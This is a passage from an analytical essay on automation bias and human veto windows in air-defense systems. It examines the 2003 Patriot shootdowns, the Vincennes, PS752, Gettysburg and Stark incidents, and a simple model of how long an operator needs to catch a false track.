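*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the Army's work on fitting Patriot to the people who use it. Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation and says it leads people to monitor the system less and to accept its recommendations without thinking.

The word "unwarranted" matters because relying on the computer is often sensible. In the earlier wartime example, 99.6 percent of confirmed tracks are real, so an operator who always agrees with the computer will almost always be right. But this operator adds nothing to the computer's judgment. Suppose a careful check exposes half of all false tracks, and the operator makes that check only one time in five and otherwise accepts the label. The operator then catches 10 percent of false tracks instead of 50 percent. Because false tracks are rare, the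 crew's record may still look excellent until one appears.

Even an operator who is willing to doubt the system may lose vigilance and fail to notice when to do so. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, asked Hawley how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect sustained, high vigilance from people who monitor automated systems. He also points to evidence that people who no longer control a system directly take longer to detect a fault and to take over. At the earlier example's rate of one convincing false track in 1,000 hours, an operator working eight-hour shifts would see one about every 125 shifts.

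Giving operators less to do doesn't necessarily free them to look for errors. In the drone experiment, people with the veto no longer had to arm or fire anything, yet they answered routine questions about as slowly as people at level 1. Mitchell and colleagues think the people with the veto needed more mental effort to keep track of what the computer was doing. The sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so the experiment couldn't measure how much worse this becomes in the seventh hour of a quiet watch.

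### Hawley's argument from Patriot

Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto fully automated". The crew may have the authority and the button to stop a launch during the countdown, but they can't use either unless they have learned when the computer is likely to be wrong and what evidence would reveal the error.

Hawley's evidence comes from how the Army prepared its Patriot crews before the two shootdowns of 2003. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. According to Hawley, the developers didn't fully fix the problem in software upgrades, and nobody told crews about it through their training or procedures. Patriot units learned to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army tested crews on those same drills,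 so they could become very good at them and believe they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion posts.

Much of this was avoidable. Patriot crews had reported near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, and Hawley warned in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. The Army afterwards staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers and trained them less.

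In 2004 he and his colleagues made two main recommendations: the Army should develop more expert crews, and it should reconsider the roles of automation and operators so that soldiers made the final decision to fire. By this standard, a soldier who simply goes along with the computer hasn't made the decision. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing situations with surprises they hadn't been briefed on.

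By 2017 Hawley had extended these proposals. He argued that crews should begin by accepting that the system can be wrong, then learn from experience when they can trust it. They need long, hands-on training with difficult cases and enough time in the job to become proficient. He also wanted developers to try out prototypes with expert operators early enough to change the design. Such trials might have exposed a weakness in Patriot's automatic mode, which offers few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without taking over completely.

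Hawley had direct access to the crews, the tests and the Army's investigations, so his account of what went wrong is hard to dismiss. His case for better training as the remedy is weaker. He had no comparable group of well-trained crews who faced the same false tracks and rejected them, so he can't show how many wrong shots better training would have prevented. In 2017 he himself wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising such systems, and that reliable supervision was in many respects unreasonable to expect of them.

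### What training and displays can add

A defender of the veto can reply that Hawley describes badly prepared crews, and that trained people do reject false tracks. Some of his own evidence supports this. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees how to query the system to confirm or refute its classification of a track, and has included incidents like the two shootdowns in their training. An operator who has practised this already knows which question to ask and can spend the window getting the answer. Commander Robertson says USS Carney's crew had 9 to 20 seconds to judge a ballistic missile. This suggests that a practised crew can make at least one kind of judgment in that time, though establishing whose aircraft is on the screen may take longer.

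However, Hawley reports that the Army didn't make the training substantially longer, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in later operational tests. They were most common when a test departed from its script and crews met something they hadn't trained for. Drills on known kinds of false track may therefore do little to prepare crews for a new kind.

Training people to doubt the computer can also make them reject real threats. Of 1,000 confirmed tracks in the wartime example, 4 are false. A crew that rejects half the false tracks and 1 percent of the real ones will avoid 2 wrong shots and leave about 10 missiles unengaged. In the peacetime example, where 800 of 1,000 tracks are false, the same crew will avoid 400 wrong shots and leave 2 real threats unengaged. Instructors therefore have to teach crews when to be suspicious as well as how to make the check.

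Better displays could shorten the check. A veto countdown could show the strongest reason for doubt, such as "no second radar has this track" or "inside a friendly return route". It could also show the seconds left until the last possible launch, which may come after the countdown ends. An operator who saw time to spare could put an engage hold on that one track and keep checking.

The drone experiment gives this some support. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced a table of times with a colored timeline, people answered questions faster, which suggests they had more attention to spare, but they dealt with the drones no faster. At level 4, the researchers added warnings of upcoming busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. People with this extra help performed worst in the busy session, apparently because they tried to improve the whole schedule instead of handling what was coming next.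 A display that lists every possible doubt about every track could affect an air-defense crew the same way.

### The shortest useful window

None of these experiments supports a single number for the shortest useful window. The override study shows that a shorter limit can make people perform worse, and the drone experiment shows that even 30 seconds may not be enough for an operator busy with another task. But we can calculate how often a crew must succeed for a particular wait to be worthwhile.

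Take the supersonic missile again. A crew that waits more than 4 seconds loses its second shot, which raises the chance of a real missile getting through from 4 to 20 percent. Let k be the share of false tracks that the crew rejects during the wait, and assume that it never rejects a real one. As before, q is the chance that the track is false, W is the harm of a wrong shot and L is the harm of a missed threat. Waiting is better than firing early if

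W/L > (0.16/k) × (1 − q)/q

and better than not firing at all if

W/L < (0.8/(1 − k)) × (1 − q)/q

Waiting can be better than both firing early and holding fire altogether only if k, the share of false tracks the crew catches, is greater than one-sixth. The chance that the track is false cancels out, so this limit is the same in peace and war. It would be higher if the crew sometimes rejected real missiles. The operator described above, who checks one track in five, catches 10 percent of the false ones, which is below the limit.

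The same limit sets a minimum window length for a particular crew and console. If a completed check exposes half of all false tracks, the operator has to finish it more than a third of the time. For someone who looks at the countdown every 10 seconds and then needs 8 seconds to act, the window must be longer than 11 seconds. With an alarm that gets their attention within a second, a little over 8 seconds is enough. If the display also cut the rest of the process from 8 seconds to 3, the operator could always finish within 4 seconds, before the crew lost any shot. But if the decisive evidence has to come from a headquarters that takes 20 seconds to reply, even the full 17-second hold is too short, regardless of the alarm or display on the battery's console.

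A commander can measure k by inserting false tracks without warning into long, busy exercises and recording how many the crew rejects before the window closes. Operators who know a false track is coming will notice it sooner than they normally would, so an announced test will make the window look more useful than it is. The exercises should also include real threats, because a crew that expects a trick may veto everything.

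## Why did the hold improvised for Patriot in 2003 fail?

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, some Patriot units began keeping their launchers from firing so that they could take a second look at each track. Ten days after that shootdown, the order that ended such a hold also fired Patriot missiles, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

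Patriot was in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed the system's performance for the Pentagon. But in both shootdowns, the system had labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile.

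### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

The British Board of Inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It concluded that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's path changed. A jet approaching a runway eventually levels off or turns, while a missile aimed at the radar has to keep heading for it.

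Hawley (2007) puts the time for the same decision at less than 10 seconds, while the British board puts it at just under a minute. The two figures may cover different periods, such as the whole approach and the time left after the IFF query. The crew could have watched the track for another 20 seconds if they had a minute, but not if they had under 10 seconds. The British figure has better support, because the board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his in passing. FlightGlobal also reports just under a minute, but adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks.

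Much of the evidence that could have corrected the label was missing. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen didn't know to follow the procedure for flying without it. The battery could send secure Mode 4 queries, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, but if a power failure had disabled the whole IFF set, the Tornado wouldn't have answered a Mode 1 query either.

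The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked the wider picture of friendly flights. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly, even without an IFF response. If the crew had waited, they would therefore have had to rely mostly on the aircraft's flight path, the only kind of evidence the battery could collect by itself.

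The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile made the mistake easier. They covered many such missiles from around the world instead of just the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it began a routine descent. The planners who wrote the return procedures for Ali Al Salem also had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions.

The crew had followed the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that CENTCOM's investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board agreed that the crew had complied but counted the rules among the causes, because they let a crew fire in self-defense at a mislabeled friendly aircraft.

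### Launchers in standby

After the Tornado shootdown, some units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers in standby, so it could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before the system engaged.

They had good reason to want a hold. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station, describes hundreds of false missile tracks on Patriot screens. Before the invasion, Riggs had lived with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, where soldiers told his team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18 and that an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, had burst into the operations center shouting at them not to fire. An internal Army report later found that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's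 training simulator couldn't reproduce the false tracks for practice.

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. If there were also 200 false missile tracks, about 96 percent of all missile tracks would have been false. Most of the false tracks may have been easy to recognize, which would make the share lower among convincing ones. Even so, crews could not safely fire at every track displayed as a missile.

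On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to CENTCOM's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made the batteries and the command center more confident that the aircraft was a missile.

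The battalion's tactical director, who ran the air battle from the command center, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. According to White's father, who heard the account from Navy officials, White saw two missiles rise and tried to evade them, but they hit his aircraft within 10 seconds.

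The Washington Post reports that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news story, quotes CENTCOM's summary that the center ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. According to the summary, soldiers also broke the procedures for obtaining that status, but it doesn't specify how. If they skipped a check of the track or the firing mode, the written procedures for the hold included a safeguard that the crew didn't use.

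The accounts also disagree on what the radars had detected. CENTCOM says they detected an F/A-18 that was misclassified as a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the missile track was false and came from electromagnetic interference. In his explanation, the PAC-3 interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found no missile there and locked on to White's jet.

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals, and that the software had linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft nearby. He did not have the classified records. If he was right, the agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have misled both.

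### How ending the hold fired the missiles

Standby applied to all launches at once, so the crew could not use it to block a single shot. When standby ended, a crew in automatic mode still needed time to veto a shot, but the system could already have classified the track and prepared the engagement while the launchers were in standby. If Patriot still had the veto countdown of its 1987 design, even the longest setting, 30 seconds, could have run out before the launchers left standby, leaving the crew no time to veto.

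Standby also gave officers a reason to end the hold too soon. An officer who believes a missile is seconds away will want to ready the launchers first and check the track while they come up. This is sensible in semi-automatic mode, where ready launchers still wait for approval, but in automatic mode they can fire before the officer has finished checking. The more urgent a track looked, the earlier an officer would want the launchers ready, so the hold was most likely to fail on the tracks that most needed a second look.

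Hawley says the tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. This was an easy mistake to make because a launcher in standby doesn't fire in either mode, so the battalion couldn't tell from the launchers' behavior what would happen when they became ready. The battery's crew may have known the mode and taken the order as a decision to fire. A reply such as "automatic mode, will fire when ready" would have taken a few seconds and might have exposed the misunderstanding.

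The crew also needed to use the hold to check the track. Riggs's sources say an operator could press one tab on the display to see whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone at the forward battery had checked.

According to the same sources, another battery about 100 miles farther south saw the second F/A-18 change on its screen from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and held fire. They had more time because they were farther back. A missile flying at 3,000 miles an hour takes two minutes to cover 100 miles, so distance alone may explain much of the difference between the two crews.

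The next day the forward battery's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed those tracks were friendly aircraft too. These details are hard to check because Riggs had left the unit before the shootdown, didn't name his sources, and reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

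*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases for a theory that military accidents can begin with software decisions made decades earlier, often with little input from the people who will use the system. The theory fits the broad missile criteria and the automatic mode that Patriot took from Safeguard. It explains less about the standby hold, which units adopted in the field within ten days of the first shootdown. Although the old design limited the units' choices, someone still had to tell every officer what "ready" would do.

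### The dispute over stopping the missiles in flight

An Army board of inquiry concluded that there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. It recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how an event ended to overrate how clear the warnings were at the time. He thought the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders had encouraged.

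Some evidence supported the board's position. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, and the speed reading was one tab away. The southern battery had looked at similar data and decided not to fire.

The southern crew was deciding whether to launch and had more time, whereas the forward crew would have had less than 10 seconds if White's father was right about the flight. In that time the tactical director would have had to realize that missiles had launched on an order he had meant only as preparation, find evidence that the target was not a missile, and get an abort order to the battery. If Hawley is also right that the interceptor found the jet only after switching on its seeker, the screens may not have shown that an aircraft was in danger until the last moments. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, and Riggs's sources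 describe them as euphoric because they thought they had destroyed a missile.

An abort was therefore technically possible but unlikely. The missing recordings make it hard to show that the evidence was clear enough at the time. In December 2004, a CENTCOM spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine threatening missiles. Eight of these engagements succeeded and one probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. American units made 11 engagements in all, including two against friendly aircraft.

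The board traced the shootdowns partly to the Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. They also found that air-defense systems shared much less information than people assumed, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

The board also criticized Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. With about 60 Patriot batteries in operation, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Even if the system mislabelled only one sighting in a million, two million sightings would produce two wrong shots if nobody caught the errors. The board called for safe return corridors for aircraft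 and for more operator control, which would require changes to the software and displays.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more control without adding much time. His view is plausible for checking the speed reading, which took one press of a tab. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in Iraq, and hoped that the Pentagon would modify it without slowing future military operations.

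### Permission from the Air Force

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. They could engage only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved it.

Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this rule to work, and he thinks it in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries fired no more missiles during the campaign. Luckily, they also faced no more Iraqi ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how many the rule would have let through.

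In the earlier ballistic missile example, the crew could hold fire for about 50 seconds. If a controller takes 20 seconds to answer each request and handles them one at a time, the third answer comes after 60 seconds, too late if all three missiles arrived together. Requiring approval could also disarm a battery with poor communications. FlightGlobal reports that the battery that shot down the Tornado had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. If it had needed the Air Force's approval for each engagement and couldn't get it through its makeshift radio relay, it would have spared the Tornado but also let the Iraqi missile through.

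With ballistic missiles exempted, the rule would still have protected the Tornado, but not White's F/A-18, which the system showed as a ballistic missile. An exemption would need another check on the label, such as the speed reading. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept authority over any Patriot shot.

### Weapon Safe and later tests

The Army later replaced the standby hold with a control called Weapon Safe. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that standby had not been a good way to prevent automatic engagements. In 2003 the tactical director could not ready the launchers without letting the system fire. Under Weapon Safe, which also blocks automatic engagements, the launchers can be readied, but the system will not engage a track until an operator explicitly consents.

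The British focused on the evidence that had been missing, the aircraft's IFF response. The officer who reviewed their inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The RAF also planned to fit all its aircraft of that type with a new IFF system by mid-2007.

The Army also tried to change who made the decision. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, it added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If the idea worked, this larger team would take over the decision to fire from battalion headquarters and the two people in a battery's van. Hawley, who took part in the test as an evaluator, wrote that the center had to show that it made decisions more accurate and could make them in time.

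Hawley reported in 2007 that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in that test, as were the lost tracks and broken connections that led to them. He gave no rate, so we can't tell whether the changes had reduced the danger. The crews had also not met their training goals before the test. A better-prepared unit might have used the new center better, and Hawley warned that poor training would make the test a poorer measure of the changes.

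According to Hawley, when the Army's developers then asked for a conditional release of the software, their request mostly ignored these human problems. By 2011 Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, had similarly concluded from the most recent Patriot test that the system had become so complex that its operators needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

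## What have other crews done with the time they had?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most. Other crews have had longer and still fired at an airliner, and at least one recognized a real missile in about 90 seconds. The cases differ in how much time the crew had, what it learned in that time, what the weapon would have done if nobody had acted, and whether a person or a machine fired.

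### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Captain Will Rogers made the decision to fire, and the ship would have held fire if he had done nothing.

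The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that about 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between Rogers first hearing of a possible air threat and his decision to fire. That is three times the longest hold in the earlier example of a subsonic missile. Rogers chose to wait for part of that time. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he let it come to about 10. At roughly 380 knots, the airliner took about a minute and a half to fly from 20 miles to 10.

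Much of what Rogers heard in that time was wrong. An operator had picked up an IFF reply of a kind the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, but the crew attributed it to the airliner. Crew members also reported that the airliner was descending toward them, while the ship's recordings show it climbing. The Americans radioed warnings and got no answer. A hostile pilot might have ignored them, but so might an airline crew that was busy talking to air traffic control or didn't realize the warnings were meant for it.

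A naval analyst named Wills, interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025), says the people watching the display believed they saw an F-14 descending to attack, and he concludes that what is on a screen can be deceptive. But the recordings show that the system had the right altitude, though the crew had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's team thought that stress and fixation on the task might have led people to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

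The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because his ship wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't heading for it. Still, his judgment suggests that the evidence needed to reach the right answer was available in those 3 minutes 40 seconds. Another minute would have helped the Vincennes crew only if they had used it to recheck the aircraft's altitude or IFF code.

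### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then put its air defenses on high alert for a counterattack. About four hours later, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran. A unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. The unit used a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles.

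The times below are from the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), converted to Tehran time. The report gives a margin of error of three seconds either way.

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | Operator detects a target | 0 |
| 06:14:21 | Operator tries to report it to the coordination center; the message does not get through | 25 |
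| 06:14:41 | Operator fires the first missile | 45 |
| 06:14:59 | The first missile's fuse activates near the airliner | 63 |
| 06:15:11 | Operator fires the second missile | 75 |
| 06:15:24 | Last contact between the second missile and the Tor | 88 |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground | 267 |

According to the Iranian investigators, the crew did not realign the Tor with north after moving it, so every object appeared 107 degrees clockwise of its true direction. The airliner was southeast of the unit, at a bearing of 143 degrees, but appeared at 250 degrees, roughly the direction from which a missile from Iraq would come. Further observations with the same radar could not have corrected the bearing.

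Binnie points out in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the coordination center might have noticed the mistake if it had received the operator's report, because it had cleared the flight. It had approved the engine start about 20 minutes earlier, under a new procedure meant to prevent this kind of misidentification. The operator waited 20 seconds for the center's response, but the link had failed.

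Under Iranian procedure, an operator who couldn't reach the center had to hold fire. The operator fired anyway, so the vehicle must have lacked any mechanism to enforce the rule. A launcher that needed a code from the center to fire would not have shot down the airliner, but it would also have left the unit defenseless if a real attack had cut the link.

He could also have used 30 more seconds for checks and still had one shot, because he launched the second missile 30 seconds after the first. Giving up the second shot would have been a considerable risk for a unit expecting cruise missiles, but the unit was also close to a busy international airport.

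Some useful evidence was available inside the vehicle. A team of officials examined the case in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), using classified intelligence and public evidence. Missile experts told the team that the misalignment should not have affected the target's apparent speed or climb. An airliner that has just taken off typically climbs 10 to 15 meters a second, so this one would have gained roughly 450 to 700 meters in the 45 seconds before the first launch. An incoming cruise missile would normally stay low. However, the team didn't know how precisely this Tor displayed altitude.

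IFF may have been useless. The airliner's transponder was working, but military experts told the Canadians that Russian IFF sets may query on a different radio band from the one airliners answer on. If so, no airliner would reply, and the crew could not have told from the lack of a reply whether the target was an airliner. The Tor also has a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, though the glow near the horizon could have made them hard to see.

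The operator could probably still have saved the aircraft after firing. The Tor steers its missile by radio, and the Canadian team's experts thought he could have prevented a hit by stopping the guidance at any time before the intercept, which gave him another 18 seconds. He spent the pause between shots checking whether the target was still flying and did not reconsider what it was. When he saw it still flying, he took this as a sign that the first missile had failed and fired again.

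### What Canada and Ukraine dispute

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner. SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* quotes a senior Ukrainian official who told the news agency AFP anonymously that Iran's July 2020 account was "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story so often.

The timeline is fairly well supported. Iran's final report of March 2021 moved several of the times by two or three seconds, which is within the stated error, and changed the misalignment from 107 degrees to 105. Security-camera footage shows two launches about 30 seconds apart, and the Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's times. The team also found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the attack, and thought it very unlikely that the operator had authority to fire without approval.

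The attempted call to the coordination center is much less certain. The center's recordings contain no such message, and the Canadians could not confirm that the operator ever tried to send one. If he didn't, he wasn't waiting for an answer during the 20 seconds before the first launch.

The Canadian team found no sign of jamming. If the link did fail, the team thought it more likely that Iran's own units, all on high alert, had overloaded the network. This weakens the case for treating a failed link as evidence of attack. In Tehran, that rule would have made the operator more confident that a false threat was real.

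The Guard's aerospace commander, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said three days after the shootdown that the operator had 10 seconds to decide. In the official timeline, 45 seconds passed between detection and launch. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the engagement, but the operator waited 20 seconds even after the failed call.

Canada's main objection is that Iran blamed the operator for failures that his commanders should have caught. According to Iran, the crew moved the Tor 100 meters at 04:54, which introduced the error, then kept it on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the flight took off. Canada doubted both claims, because a move that short would not normally require a new alignment and a unit on the highest alert would be unlikely to leave its radar off for more than an hour.

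The dispute matters because four other airliners left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39. If the radar was off, Flight 752 was the first departure the operator could have seen since the move, and he had about seven minutes to find the error before the plane appeared. If the radar was on, all four earlier flights would have seemed to come from the wrong direction, and the crew and its commanders had over an hour to ask why. The Canadian team thought the radar was more likely on, and concluded that Iran had tracked several aircraft that morning without being able to tell airliners from threats.

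Iran's final report also said that the airline should have followed events on social media and assessed the risk for itself. The airline replied that neither it nor its pilots had received a warning from any Iranian authority, and the Canadians found no record of one. Closing the airspace would have protected Flight 752 better than any delay before firing. The Iranian military had judged the risk of misidentifying a flight from Tehran to be low, and left the airport open.

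The final report doesn't cover how the military trained and supervised the crew, so nobody outside Iran knows whether the operator had practised for a lost link. The Canadians obtained unconfirmed information that he may have been a trainer on the Tor. If he was, inexperience with the system is a poor explanation for what he did.

### USS Gettysburg

Almost five years later, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets. Gettysburg, which is in the same class as Vincennes, was in charge of air defense for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the carrier's jets were returning from strikes on the Houthis, who had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected.

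Several sources of information about the jets had failed or weakened by then. According to Marine Corps Times, Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shots, but it had performed poorly for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had repeated faults, that the radar plane overhead had radar trouble, and that Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land. Full coverage returned only shortly before the engagements, so the crew had little time to follow the jets' paths.

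The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had also taken over in the ship's combat information center while the jets were returning, and didn't know that the IFF was faulty. The jets appeared as unknown on their screens. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which removed the most likely innocent explanation for an unknown track approaching the carrier.

Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC (three hours behind local time), according to investigators, Gettysburg's crew fired one SM-2 missile at each of two F/A-18s that they had mistaken for cruise missiles. The two airmen in the first jet watched the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, then another launch, and switched on their afterburners. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

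A person chose to fire, and the investigators blamed the captain most of all. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it. They considered his decision wrong given all the information available on the ship. The public version of their report doesn't include how long he had to decide, but a ship that detects a subsonic missile at the horizon has to fire within about a minute and a quarter.

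The strike group's lawyer was among the first to notice a problem. At 11:25 the lawyer saw the blue symbols of friendly aircraft on what the ships had labelled an anti-ship missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, apparently the officer overseeing the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report.

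Those five minutes were not a hold-fire window, because they began with the report of the first engagement and both missiles had left the ship by the end of 11:26. Even an immediate order would have come too late to prevent the first launch, and there was about a minute, and certainly less than two, to prevent the second. After that, an order to hold fire could have helped only by making the crew divert a missile in flight or by protecting other aircraft.

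Other aircraft needed protection, including a third Super Hornet that Gettysburg targeted but didn't fire at. The public account doesn't explain why it didn't fire. TWZ reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire, so an order might not have worked.

The accounts differ slightly about the second missile. The Washington Times reports that it deactivated before impact, which could mean that someone aboard the cruiser stopped it. The jet's crew saw its motor burn out and thought they had outrun it. If someone did stop it, this was a rare late abort that worked.

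U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes, which are too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg, and poor cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means that someone who sees a reason not to shoot says so firmly enough to change the captain's mind. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only 7 of the previous 45 days. Breaking Defense adds that crew members relied too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

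The Navy has since found the same IFF problem on other ships, spent more than 55 million dollars correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. Repairing the IFF would probably have prevented this shootdown. The repair would help less if a crew's IFF failed again, unless the next watch learned of the fault and someone was willing to contradict the captain.

### USS Stark and the harm from holding

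On 17 May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark made the opposite mistake in the Persian Gulf. An Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the ship. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and called the attack an error.

American radar aircraft had been following the jet for about an hour, and Stark's crew knew it was there. The jet fired the first missile from roughly 22 nautical miles away, a distance that a missile flying at 300 meters per second covers in about 2 minutes 15 seconds. Unaware of the launch, the crew radioed the pilot, asked him to identify himself and got no answer. Their radar gave no warning of the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one only seconds before it struck.

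The frigate's Phalanx did not fire because it was not in automatic mode. The crew regarded Iraqi jets as routine. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, held the captain and his officers responsible for failing to prepare the ship's defenses. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the gun sat near the stern and the ship's structure blocked part of its view forward. But it would have given the ship a chance even if nobody recognized the attack in time.

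The attack on Stark influenced Vincennes's shootdown of Iran Air 655 less than 14 months later. After the attack, the Navy told captains in the Gulf more plainly that they didn't have to let the other side shoot first. Stark's crew had treated an unanswered radio call as a reason to ask again, while Vincennes's crew treated it as a sign of hostility. The silence was weak evidence in both cases, but after the losses on Stark, captains expected more harm from waiting and so needed less evidence before firing.

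### The Silkworm attack of 1991

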